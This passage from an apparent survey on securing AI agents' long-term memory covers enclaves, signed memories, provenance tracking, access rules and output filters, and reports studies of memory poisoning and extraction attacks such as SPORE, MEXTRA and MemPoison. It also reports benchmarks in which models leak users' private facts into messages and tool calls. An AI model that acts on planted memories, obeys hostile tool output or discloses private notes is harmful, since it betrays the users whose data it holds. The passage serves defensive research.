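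3. **Key release.** If the checks succeed, the enclave gets access to the keys for the notes. The user can hold the master key, or the enclave can derive it in a way that depends on the attested code.
4. **Search and decryption.** The enclave loads encrypted records from ordinary storage, decrypts them in its protected memory and selects the relevant notes.
5. **Inference.** The language model receives the notes and the request, and writes a response.
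6. **Encrypted output.** The enclave sends the response through a connection that it encrypts itself, so the operator sees only ciphertext.

MemTrust includes the attestation report in the setup of the encrypted connection, which ends inside the enclave, so an operator cannot place a different program between the employee and the real enclave. The fingerprint also covers the access rules. If an administrator changed them to let another agent read the notes, the fingerprint would change and the employee's device would refuse to connect.

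The protection in step 5 depends on where the model runs. MemTrust can run a small open-weight model, Qwen3 8B, on a GPU with its own protected memory, so the notes never leave the protected hardware. To use a more powerful commercial model, the enclave has to send text to the model's provider. The enclave first replaces names and other identifiers with placeholders, then restores them in the reply. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the provider might still infer private details from the remaining text. For note (a), the provider would probably still receive the date and the kind of clinic.

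### Cached model state

Most large models run on GPUs, so protecting only the CPU's memory is not enough. The KV cache, which holds a model's intermediate results for the text in its context, is in GPU memory and can reveal the notes.

Forough and colleagues cite a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals, which let one program read data that another had left in shared GPU memory. Attackers could use it to reconstruct another user's entire conversation. An attack on the office assistant could expose any note in its context, no matter how well the database had encrypted it.

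Nvidia's H100 GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protected area to GPU memory, including the model and its cache. The main processor encrypts data before sending it to the GPU. This mode still requires an enclave on the main processor to start the process and verify the whole system. On phones and other small devices, researchers have protected the cache with ARM's TrustZone, but its small secure memory limits how much context the model can keep.

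### What enclaves cost

The measured slowdowns are modest for ordinary use. Forough and colleagues report that the H100's confidential mode reduces throughput by 4% to 8%, and by less when the GPU handles many requests at once. Zhou and colleagues report that MemTrust's overall overhead is below 20% for a store of business documents and emails. Searching the index takes 15% to 20% longer because the search reads from scattered locations in encrypted memory. Attestation adds 150 to 250 milliseconds once per session, when a device connects.

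Hiding the access pattern slows the system more. The operator can't read the records MemTrust loads, but can see when it fetches data from storage. The enclave therefore fetches one or more dummy groups of embeddings for each group a search needs, and discards the dummies after decryption. One dummy per real group doubles the work and halves the number of searches the system can handle, so the figure of less than 20% can't include this protection. Zhou and colleagues describe the protection as weaker than oblivious RAM. An operator who watches for long enough may still find patterns in the timing and size of the traffic.

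Enclaves also make software harder to maintain. Updating a single Python package can require rebuilding and re-signing the whole enclave image, and other applications need special code to check the enclave's attestation before they can connect.

### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave's user has to trust the chip maker and the software inside the enclave instead of the cloud operator. With MemTrust, the employee still has to trust AMD's security processor, the virtual machine's operating system kernel, the Python interpreter and MemTrust's own code. Zhou and colleagues consider Python a significant risk because an attacker might exploit a flaw in it with a malicious request. They therefore keep the master keys in a smaller, more privileged component, which should protect the keys even if the Python part is compromised, although any notes already decrypted there would be exposed.

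Forough and colleagues describe several attacks on Intel's SGX, an older type of enclave that protects part of a program. In controlled-channel attacks, a malicious operating system extracts secrets by tracking the order in which the enclave uses pages of memory. Foreshadow and SgxPectre exploited the way processors run some instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed, and Foreshadow recovered keys from enclaves. These attacks don't transfer directly to AMD's design, but they show that an operator who can't read an enclave's memory may still learn what is in it.

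Shortcuts taken for speed create further weaknesses. Some systems keep only part of a model in an enclave and disguise the data they send to an ordinary GPU. In 2026, researchers found that a common way to speed up this disguising reused secret values, and they recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes. The attack broke the separation these systems rely on, although it stole the model rather than its users' notes.

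Attestation also doesn't prove that the data is up to date. An operator could start a genuine enclave with last month's copy of the store. MemTrust guards against this with a method similar to the one described in the section on encryption.

Few agents have protection of this kind so far. Forough and colleagues report that none of the enclave frameworks already in use protects an agent's long-term vector store, and they list this as an open problem. MemTrust addresses it but is only a prototype. Most of the evidence on speed and security comes from systems that run a model for a single request and need neither long-term memory nor tools.

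### The model still reads every note

A working enclave prevents a storage thief or database operator from reading the notes or their embeddings. Unlike ordinary encryption, it also protects the notes from the machine's operator while the assistant is using them. It does much less against someone who sends a malicious email, because the email's text enters the enclave with the rest of the inbox.

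Attestation shows that the expected program is running on genuine hardware. Forough and colleagues point out that it does not verify whether the program's inputs are true or its instructions are safe. An attested tool can return harmful text, and a model tampered with before installation will pass the check if its fingerprint matches the expected one. Once the assistant sends data to an outside service, the enclave cannot control what happens to it.

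If a malicious email gets the model to include the clinic appointment in a reply, the mail tool sends that reply like any other message. With note (c), no such manipulation is needed, because the enclave passes the false address to the model just as ordinary decryption does.

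## Signing memories and tracking where they came from

When the assistant decrypts note (c), the matching tag shows that the record is unchanged, but not that the note is true or which program wrote it. If the assistant and a calendar tool share the secret key, either could have produced the tag.

A digital signature can identify a note's author. The author signs the note with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature can't show that the note is true, because an author can also sign a false statement.

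### Signing and checking an entry

To sign a note, the program first computes a hash of its text, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one letter changes. It then combines the hash with everything else the signature should cover, and signs the result:

*m* = encode(note number, hash(text), time, author, key number)

*σ* = Sign(private key, *m*)

To check the note later, the program takes three steps:

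1. It hashes the text it has just read and compares the result with the hash in *m*.
2. It looks up the author's public key in a registry of trusted keys.
3. It runs Verify(public key, *m*, *σ*), which returns either "valid" or "invalid".

If an intruder edits the address in note (c), step 1 fails, and if they also replace the hash, step 3 fails. Signing the altered record with a different key doesn't help, because the registry lists only the assistant's real key under the assistant's name.

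The time on a signed note is not fully reliable because it comes from the author's own clock. Anyone who steals the private key can sign a new note with last month's date.

### Hash trees and checkpoints

Signatures on single notes don't reveal deleted or restored notes, so the program still needs the protected list of current records described in the encryption section. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, condenses that list into one value. For notes (a), (b) and (c) and a fourth note (d), the program hashes each note and then combines the hashes in pairs:

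*h*ₐᵦ = H(*h*ₐ, *h*ᵦ)

*h*꜀ᵈ = H(*h*꜀, *h*ᵈ)

root = H(*h*ₐᵦ, *h*꜀ᵈ)

A change to any note changes the root. To find the change, the program compares the tree with a saved copy and follows the branch where the hashes differ, which takes about 20 steps for a million notes. To prove that note (c) belongs to the tree, the program needs only the note and two hashes, *h*ᵈ and *h*ₐᵦ. Like the counter described earlier, the root must be kept out of the operator's reach.

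In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose combining hash trees with checkpoints. The agent regularly checks its memory and saves a copy, then returns to the last good copy if something goes wrong. This depends on the checks catching bad entries, and the paper does not measure how well it works. Suppose the assistant saves note (c) on Monday and makes a checkpoint on Tuesday, and the employee discovers the mistake on Friday. Tuesday's copy still contains the false address, while restoring Sunday's copy removes it along with everything useful the assistant has saved since.

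A tamper-evident log also does little by itself to prevent an attack, but it helps in investigating one afterwards. When Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, removed the log from a memory defence, neither the attack success rate nor the agent's usefulness changed.

### How a summary hides the source

Note (c) came from an email that nobody the assistant trusts had signed. The assistant wrote down the new address in its own words and signed the note with its own key. That signature is genuine, so a program that checks only signatures will treat the stranger's claim as the assistant's own knowledge.

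Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often memories lose the record of where they came from. They had several older open-weight models turn outside material into memories, using tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks. Between 96% and 100% of the memories presented the material as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. With Qwen2.5-3B, only 8% of the attacks led to a harmful action, but 99% of the memories no longer showed where the material came from and could still mislead the agent later.

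Xu and colleagues also tried filtering the finished summaries for signs of an untrusted source. This didn't lower the attack success rate, because the summaries no longer contained those signs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that checking a retrieved memory's wording cannot recover its origin if the agent discarded that information when it wrote the memory.

Widely used commercial agents have a similar problem when they summarise a long session to free up context space. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 of these automatic summaries in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both inserted every summary as a user message.

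This matters because some security tools read the latest user message to decide what the agent may do. In one of Fei and colleagues' tests, the user had named the account for a payment, and an attacker's notice gave a different one as plain data. When the tool worked from the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions and 59% with another. It never allowed this when it worked from the user's own words.

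Fei and colleagues also proved a limit on any system that sees only text. Let *p*ₗ be the chance that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*ₐ the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then

*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ TV(*P*ₗ, *P*ₐ)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could possibly tell the two kinds of text apart. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. For a convincing false change of address, the distance is close to zero, so any system that accepts most real changes must also accept most false ones. A better summariser can't fix this, because the missing information was never in the text.

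One solution attaches an authentication code to each user message when it arrives and keeps the message word for word. The agent still reads the summary, but the security tool receives only the authenticated messages. In 40 attacked episodes, no attacker's action succeeded. This works best when the user states the important detail. If an employee asks the assistant to "send the contract to my colleague", the address has to come from somewhere else, and the system still has to decide whether to trust that source.

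### Giving a derived note the lowest trust of its sources

One way to preserve the origin is to record each note's sources and give the note the lowest trust level among them:

trust(note) = min{trust(source 1), trust(source 2), …}

Suppose text typed by the employee has level 3, output from the company's own tools has level 2, and anything from outside has level 1. The stranger's email has level 1, so note (c) does too, even though the assistant wrote and signed it. If the assistant needs at least level 2 to choose a recipient, it can't use the false address without asking.

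The rule causes a problem when the assistant combines notes. Suppose it writes a project summary from the employee's instructions (level 3), the deadline in note (b), taken from the employee's own messages (level 3), and note (c) (level 1). The whole summary gets level min(3, 3, 1) = 1, so the assistant can no longer rely on the deadline either.

Long summaries will usually have this problem. If each source has an independent 5% chance of being from outside, a summary of 30 sources has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of including at least one outside source. Every later summary based on one with a low level inherits that level.

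Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by applying the rule to each claim separately. In the project summary, the deadline would keep level 3 and only the address would get level 1. It is hard to work out which source supports which claim. Their system matches details such as account numbers and addresses, and uses the least trusted source when several fit. In their tests, which included 3,680 web pages, it let no unauthorised high-risk action through.

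That result depends on correct labels, which the main tests supplied. When 20% of the source information was missing, the system blocked the attacks but also about a fifth of the legitimate actions. When the researchers forged 10% of the user confirmations, 9% of the attacks succeeded.

Low trust also does harm when an untrusted source is right. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) studies a memory that stores a probability for each possible value and caps each statement's reliability according to its source. With two possible values, a statement of reliability *r* multiplies the odds of the value it supports by *r*/(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.2 the factor is 0.25, so an attacker who repeats a false address makes it less likely. In a simulation, 50 false statements with this reliability never displaced a value that four trusted statements had established. However, a true statement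 with this reliability also makes the correct value less likely.

The same calculation also works against true corrections. At *r* = 0.3, the factor is about 0.43, which still counts against the new value. When Singh sent true corrections through a source with this rating, the memory's accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. If the colleague really had changed addresses, such a memory would probably have kept the old one.

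### How MemLineage works

*MemLineage*, published in May 2026, combines signatures, a hash tree and a record of each note's sources. Ouyang and Hou assume that the attacker knows the whole design and can write web pages, documents, tool outputs or messages from other agents, but cannot tamper with the machine running the agent, read the private keys or alter the language model.

The user, the agent and any approved tool or outside agent each have a key pair. The public keys are in a registry on the machine, which may also hold private keys for them. A signed record contains the note, its author and time, hashes of the source data and of the context in which the agent wrote it, a trust level, and a list of parent notes, which are the entries that were in the context at the time. Each parent has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new note.

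MemLineage numbers its trust levels in the opposite direction to the example above, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. The highest number among the sources is therefore the lowest trust:

trust(note) = max{trust(parent) : *w*(parent, note) > *τ*}

The developer chooses the threshold *τ*, and parents with weights at or below it don't count. The simplest scheme gives every parent a weight of 1. Alternatively, a second language model can estimate each parent's influence, which avoids downgrading a note because of irrelevant material in the context.

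When the agent retrieves a note, the program checks its signature and its place in the hash tree, then labels it with its trust level. Before a sensitive action such as sending money, the program runs a separate check on the sources of each important detail. If the recipient came from an untrusted source, the program can refuse, ask the user, or substitute a recipient from a trusted source.

Ouyang and Hou tested three scripted attacks. In the first, an author with no registered key planted a note. In the second, hostile text arrived through a route the agent accepts, and the agent signed it. In the third, the agent summarised outside material into a new note, much as the assistant did with note (c). The table gives the share of attacks that led to the sensitive action.

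| Defence | Unregistered author | Accepted route | Agent's own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Signatures and hash tree only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| *MemLineage* | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These tests used fixed scripts instead of a live model, so they show that the rules work as designed but not how often real attacks would succeed. When the summary attack was tested on live models without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10 (20%). Neither did so with MemLineage, but with so few trials, the true rates could still be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4 mini.

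The agent was more useful when a rule judged each detail separately instead of the whole context. In 13 legitimate tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material, the whole-context rule blocked every action, while the per-detail rule allowed 9 of them and still blocked all the attacker's values. The researchers supplied the trusted values themselves, but a real assistant would need a reliable source for them, such as the company directory.

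The computations are fast. Writing a note took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved notes took about 0.7, not counting calls to a second model to estimate the weights. Proofs from the hash tree could become slow in a large store, however. They took 0.016 milliseconds with 16 entries and 0.3 with 256, although the number of hashes in each proof only doubled. The prototype may be recomputing much of the tree each time. If so, a proof for 100,000 entries would take over a tenth of a second.

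### Where the record of sources breaks

If no parent has a weight above the threshold, MemLineage treats the new note as trusted. An attacker can exploit this if the agent fails to record the untrusted source or the second model underestimates that source's influence.

The link can also fade over a series of summaries. Suppose the second model gives the first link a weight of 0.9, and each later link 70% of the one before:

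0.9 → 0.63 → 0.44 → 0.31 → 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, the warning about the stranger's email survives four rounds of rewriting. In the fifth, the weight falls below the threshold, and the false address becomes trusted. A lower threshold preserves the warning for longer but also lets weaker links downgrade useful notes.

Ouyang and Hou suggest a stricter setting that refuses sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded source. This closes one of the gaps, but it also blocks actions based on notes the user dictated directly, unless the user confirms the action again.

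Louck tested a defence modelled on MemLineage with eight language models, and 47% of the attempts to disguise an untrusted source succeeded. In a follow-up test with three of the models, refusing actions whenever the source was unclear stopped the attacks that used summaries, but it also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear source. Of the attacks that passed hostile content through a trusted tool, 74% still succeeded. In such an attack, an assistant might send a stranger's email to a translation service and then treat an address in the translation as the service's own information.

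Louck's alternative marks a tool's output as untrusted if anything the agent sent to the tool was untrusted. The agent can act on an untrusted value only if two independent trusted parties confirm it or the user approves that exact action. No attack succeeded against this system in the tests. It still relies on correct initial labels, so a contacts service that had already imported the false address on its own could return it as trusted.

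### Stolen keys and mistaken authors

All these systems rely on the security of the machine that holds the signing keys. Malware on the assistant's machine could sign any note in the assistant's name, or in the employee's if that key is there too. The theft of OpenClaw data described in the background section included the private key of the victim's device, and a signing key kept in the same directory would have been stolen too. Special hardware can prevent malware from copying the key, but malware that controls the assistant can still use the hardware to sign notes.

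A hash tree limits the damage if another machine keeps a copy of the root. The malware then can't change older notes without being detected, and the developer can distrust everything added after the infection began. The developer should identify those later notes by their position in the log rather than their dates, because the malware can put a false date in a signed record.

A note can also be wrong even when the keys are safe and the author is honest. The employee might mistype the deadline in note (b), or paste the stranger's email into the chat and ask the assistant to remember the new address. Fei and colleagues count pasted text as the user's own, so their system would authenticate the false address as the employee's words.

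An agent can make mistakes when it updates its memory. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies how agents misrecord who has permission to do what. Many agents write each new version of their memory from the last one and the latest messages, without rereading earlier messages. If an employee lets a colleague approve expenses "this month" and the agent leaves out the time limit, later updates can't restore it, however much space the memory has.

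One remedy tested in the paper keeps a permission only if its cited sources are valid and come from someone entitled to grant it. This should remove invented permissions, but the expense approval could still pass because the employee did grant it. Another remedy periodically rebuilds the memory from the full history, so the agent must keep that history, including any passwords that redaction was meant to remove.

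Good records of where memories came from are still useful after somebody notices a mistake. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes signed entries that link each memory to the user's original request and the tool call that produced it, so that the system can quarantine everything from a compromised session. When the employee learns that the colleague never changed addresses, the assistant could follow the links from note (c) to every summary that used it, except any whose link it had failed to record.

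## How the model can disclose what it reads from memory

Encryption and enclaves limit who can read a note, but the model has to read it in plaintext. Once note (a) is in the context, neither safeguard affects what the model writes next.

### Two routes out for note (a)

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to write to their manager and request the morning of 12 March off. The search selects note (a) because it mentions that date. The program decrypts the note and puts it into the context. The model then writes that the employee has an appointment at a fertility clinic at 9:30. The manager learns something the employee may have wanted to keep private, even though every security check worked correctly.

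The other route is a tool call, in which the agent sends a tool a message with named fields, called arguments. If the employee asks the assistant to move a meeting on 12 March, the assistant may call an outside scheduling service, which needs to know only when the employee is free. The model could still write "fertility clinic, Hill Street, 9:30" in a field for comments. The employee might read the email to the manager before it goes out, but is much less likely to see the arguments of a tool call.

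### One memory for all users

An early attack called MEXTRA, from *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), used the first route. It targeted agents that keep every user's past requests in one memory and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for the model. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks the agent to output these examples. In tests on GPT-4o agents with 200 requests in memory, 30 attacking prompts extracted 50 of those requests from a health records agent and 26 from a shopping agent.

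The health-records agent retrieved four past requests for each prompt, so 30 prompts could have retrieved 120 different ones. Many were repeats, so only 55 different requests reached the model, which disclosed 50 of them. The repeats in the search results therefore limited the leak much more than the model did. Larger memories leaked more, with the same 30 prompts extracting 31 requests from a memory of 50 and 59 from a memory of 500.

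Separating users' stores blocks this attack. Each entry carries its owner's identifier, and the program searches only the entries that belong to the current user *u*:

candidates(*u*) = {*m* in the store : owner(*m*) = *u*}

When another user sends a request, note (a) is not a candidate for retrieval, however closely the request resembles it, so the model never reads the note. The user identifier has to come from the login, because an attacker could put any name in the text of a request.

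*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how commercial services separate users' memories. ChatGPT and Claude tie memories to an account. Mem0 keeps everyone's entries in the same database and filters them by identifiers for the user, agent, session and application. Like AgentCore's namespaces, these filters protect users only if the developer sets them correctly.

Separation also makes an assistant less useful to a team. If two employees work on the same project, each has to tell the assistant about the deadline in note (b).

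### A malicious tool and a separate store

Gao and colleagues then showed that a tool can obtain a user's memories despite this separation. In their attack, SPORE, the attacker offers a tool through a public marketplace and can change its replies after users connect it to their agents. The attacker can't see the victim's model, prompts or memory store, and can reach the agent only when a user's request leads it to call the tool.

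SPORE exploits the fact that many agents search their memory when a tool replies, as well as when the user writes. The tool's reply therefore influences which notes the program decrypts, and hostile text in the reply can induce the model to include those notes in its next call to the same tool. The program searches only the victim's own store, so the separation between stores works as designed but does not prevent the theft. The hostile instruction can also stay in the conversation or the memory store and restart the theft during later, unrelated requests.

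Gao and colleagues tested agents whose memory held 200 records from conversations between doctors and patients. The table gives the share of records that the tool received.

| Model | 200 requests that call the tool | 20 requests that call the tool, each followed by unrelated questions | One request that calls the tool, then 200 everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 47.0% | 76.5% |
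| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 42.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69.0% | 30.0% | 75.0% |

The researchers treat the first condition as having unlimited triggers. In the second, the instruction stays only in the current conversation, and a single trigger recovered 14% of the records on GPT-5-mini. In the third, the agent saves the instruction to long-term memory, so one trigger is enough. The everyday questions in that test resembled the saved entry, which made the agent more likely to retrieve it. With less similar questions, the tool still received 42% of the records.

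SPORE recovered between 30% and 68% of the records on Dify and Coze, two commercial agent platforms that the researchers connected to Mem0 and filled with test data. The victim might notice something is wrong, because the agent on GPT-5-mini properly answered only 62% of requests in the first condition. Some agents also identify the user when they log in to a tool, so the attacker may be able to link the stolen records to a name.

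Two defences reduced the loss in the first condition on GPT-5-mini. When a second model screened the tool's replies for injected instructions, the tool still received 54.0% of the records. A system prompt that forbade sending private data to tools reduced this to 32.5%. That prompt was much more effective against the best of three older attacks, reducing the share of records received from 30% to 1.5%. SPORE was optimised to get past such instructions, so results against known attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is.

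Gao and colleagues recommend that the agent's program classify records by sensitivity and restrict which ones each tool can reach, but they did not test this. All three models in the table are more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate.

### True facts in the wrong setting

A model can also disclose private facts when nobody is attacking it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why this is wrong even if the fact is true and the recipient is harmless. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) summarises the theory as saying that the norms for sharing information depend on the type of information, its subject, the sender, the recipient and the terms on which it is shared. The clinic's receptionist should know about the employee's appointment, while the manager needs to know only that the employee will be away. When the assistant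 saves note (a), it can't decide which details are appropriate to share, because it doesn't yet know who will receive a message based on the note.

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested whether models make this distinction. They created ten fictional users with an average of 147 personal facts each, and about 46 tasks per user, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. For an average task, about 7 of the facts were necessary and 84 were inappropriate to share. GPT-5 labelled the facts while simulating people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

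Each model received all of a user's facts and wrote a message for each task five times. In the table, the violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where they were inappropriate. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
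| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o disclosed the fewest inappropriate facts but left out more than half of the necessary ones. The violation rates cover more than 200 messages per user, so the risk in any single message is much lower. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when it wrote each message five times.

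Small risks add up over many messages. If each message has an independent probability *p* of revealing a fact, the probability that at least one of *n* messages reveals it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 200, this is about 87%. An assistant that writes several emails a day would send 200 within a few months.

The models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, but also 14% of the financial facts it didn't need. Other disclosures had nothing to do with the task, such as telling a landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended or telling an emergency room about a withheld bonus.

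In some ways these results understate the problem, because the judging model counted a fact only if the message stated it in full. A message that mentioned "an appointment at a clinic on Hill Street" without saying what kind might not have counted. The results may also overstate the problem, because the models read every memory at once, while many agents retrieve only a few. The test also used invented people and no tools.

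*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 requests where a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life could distort the response. Failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3, with a median of 53%. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 18%. Everyday rates should be lower, because the researchers had searched for cases that made models fail and counted a failure if one of three responses was bad. The responses went to the user, who already knew the facts, and the same use of memory would do more harm in an email to somebody else.

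A developer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further) can't necessarily rely on its published results. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model worse at distinguishing necessary memories from inappropriate ones.

### Storing less and retrieving less

A model can't disclose a note that never reaches its context. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-5's violations rose steadily as they added facts that were inappropriate for the task, while its completeness stayed the same. Redacting notes before storage therefore helps, but it has the drawback described earlier. The assistant can easily do without the password in note (a), but it needs the appointment.

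The assistant can also store the note but retrieve it less often. Pulipaka and colleagues let a model see only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the request. Raising the required similarity from 0% to 60% reduced the failure rate with unrelated memories from 50% to zero, but the model then failed to make full use of a memory it needed in 97% of cases, up from 20%. When a second model selected the memories instead, the failure rate with unrelated memories fell only to 31%, while the failure rate with needed memories rose from 19% to 27%.

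Yang and colleagues' benchmark spreads a sensitive fact over several notes. When they limited retrieval to one note, the model never disclosed the complete fact, because no single note contained it. But the share of completed tasks fell from 20% to 13% with A-Mem and from 18% to 16% with MemGPT. Retrieving only one note would not protect note (a), which contains the whole secret.

Similarity is also a poor guide to what a recipient is allowed to know. The request for 12 March off closely matches note (a), so even a strict search would probably select that note. In a SPORE attack, the hostile tool influences which records count as similar. When the number of records per search was reduced from six to two, SPORE still recovered about 60% of the memory on GPT-5-mini, down from 90.5%.

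### Access rules outside the model

An access rule can control which notes enter the context without relying on the model's judgment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) discusses two established principles for such rules. Least privilege gives each program only the access its work requires. Complete mediation checks every access so that none can bypass the rule.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, applies this to an assistant that takes part in both private and group conversations. The program labels each note *m* with its audience *A*(*m*), the people present when the assistant recorded it. If *V* is the set of people in the current conversation, the program admits the note only if

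*V* ⊆ *A*(*m*)

so everyone now present must belong to the original audience. Suppose the employee dictated note (a) alone and discussed note (b) in a chat with a colleague. Their audiences are {employee} and {employee, colleague}. When the two people chat with the assistant again, it can use the deadline but not the appointment. If it merges both notes into one summary, the summary's audience is the overlap between the two, which is the employee alone.

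Liu tested two versions of this system on 10,000 simulated histories. None of the 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden note, while a search without the rule put forbidden notes into 82% of its contexts. The design rules out forbidden notes, so the test mainly confirms that the code implements the rule correctly.

With the rule, the five retrieved notes included on average 97% of the permitted evidence that a question needed. Without it, they included 67%, because similar facts about other people took some of the five places. When each conversation had its own store, they included 74%.

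The rule depends on identifying everyone correctly. If the system mistakes the manager for the employee, it will admit note (a). When it can't tell who is present, it uses only public notes, so the assistant temporarily loses access to most of its memory. The rule can also withhold what everyone present already knows. If the employee told two colleagues about a deadline in separate chats, the assistant can't mention it when both are present. Liu (2026) accepts this restriction in an earlier paper, *Authorization Before Context*, because guessing what people already know could cause leaks. The later system lets the owner extend a specific note to a new audience.

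The rule alone does not stop note (a) from leaking by either of the two routes. When the employee asks for an email to the manager, the program admits the note into the context because only the employee is in the conversation. Liu's guarantee covers what enters the context but not what the agent does afterwards.

A developer could extend the rule so that, before the search, it counts the manager or the scheduling service as a viewer. But then the assistant wouldn't know that the employee is busy at 9:30. It would have to store the time separately from the reason, or ask the employee to release the note.

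### Checking what goes out

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model to be discreet, but the results are inconsistent. With more cautious prompts, GPT-5 disclosed fewer inappropriate facts in *CIMemories*, but it also left out more of the necessary ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a privacy instruction reduced disclosure with A-Mem only slightly, from 13.9% of cases to 13.2%. With MemGPT, it reduced disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9%, but the model also declined all or part of a request almost twice as often.

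Yang and colleagues got much better results with a separate filter. They gave another model the finished answer and a description of what the task permitted, and let it delete passages or block the answer. Disclosure fell to zero with A-Mem and 0.3% with MemGPT. More tasks also counted as complete, but the increase came mainly from tasks that required the answer to omit unrelated personal details. But someone has to supply the permissions, and a general assistant often won't have a reliable list of what each recipient may know.

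Liu objects that an output filter acts too late, because the model has already read the forbidden fact. This matters if another company runs the model, because that company has also received the fact. But if the only concern is what the manager sees, a filter that works before the email goes out can still prevent the harm.

The program can inspect each argument in a tool request. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, found that in 81% to 88% of calls, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B sent sensitive data the tool didn't need. The rate was 36% to 76% when the prompt included explicit privacy instructions.

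Their software sits between the agent and the tool. It compares each argument with the tool's description of its inputs, then removes, generalises, replaces or shortens whatever the tool doesn't need. For the scheduling service, it might replace "fertility clinic, Hill Street, 9:30" with "busy at 9:30". Across 307 calls, the software reduced the researchers' measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and the arguments remained valid for their tasks.

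Free-text fields need more work because a comment may contain both necessary and unnecessary details. An optional language model that checks these fields raised the reduction to between 85% and 96%, but it requires another model call. The method also relies on the tool's provider to describe honestly what the tool needs. A malicious provider could list a medical history as a required input, so the developer or the user would have to review the descriptions before connecting a tool.

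### Asking the user

The assistant can also ask the employee before it sends anything. The employee can then decide for each message whether the manager should hear about the clinic, which is more reliable than leaving the decision to any filter.

To make that decision, the employee has to see the exact text and the recipient. If the prompt only requests permission to contact the scheduling service, the employee won't see any mention of the clinic. They may not suspect that the request could include it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites several studies in which ChatGPT users only partly understood what its memory held. It also describes a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in which safeguards such as anonymisation influenced judgments about sharing more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. People who think this way might approve a request to a dubious tool because the request omits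 their name.

Each question also interrupts the employee, and a single task can involve many tool calls. In the standard SPORE test, the malicious tool made five rounds of requests for each trigger. If the program asked about every call, the employee would probably approve them carelessly, as happens with a long quarantine queue. Asking only when health or financial details are about to reach a new recipient would cause fewer interruptions, but the program would have to recognise those details reliably, even when the model has paraphrased them.

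## How planted memories take effect after passing the filter

Nothing visibly went wrong when the assistant saved note (c). The harm came a week later, when the employee asked the assistant to send a contract. Write-time screening has to judge the note before that request arrives, using only the note's text, its source and the current contents of the store.

### Why a harmful note can look harmless

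Sometimes the screen simply lacks a fact, such as whether the new address in note (c) really belongs to the colleague.

A note may also be harmful only in combination with others. Instead of one email about a new address, an attacker could send three over several weeks. From these, the assistant might save that the colleague has two mailboxes, that contracts go to the newer one, and that the newer one has a certain address. A screen that checks each note separately will find little wrong with any of them. But if a later search puts all three into the context, the model will probably conclude that the contract should go to the attacker's address.

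Other notes do nothing until a particular situation arises. For example, a note saying that the month-end report should also go to an outside auditor doesn't affect questions about calendars or contracts. It misdirects the report only when the employee asks the assistant to send it. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) warns that such entries look like normal content until something activates them, so a model that audits the memory later can easily miss them.

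### Direct, combined and dormant corruption

*MemPoison*, published in July 2026, measures how much these differences matter, using a benchmark of 1,227 cases. In 353 cases, a single note contains the whole false claim or harmful instruction (direct corruption). In 253, several notes together cause the harm (combined corruption), and in 621, a note takes effect only in a certain situation (dormant corruption).

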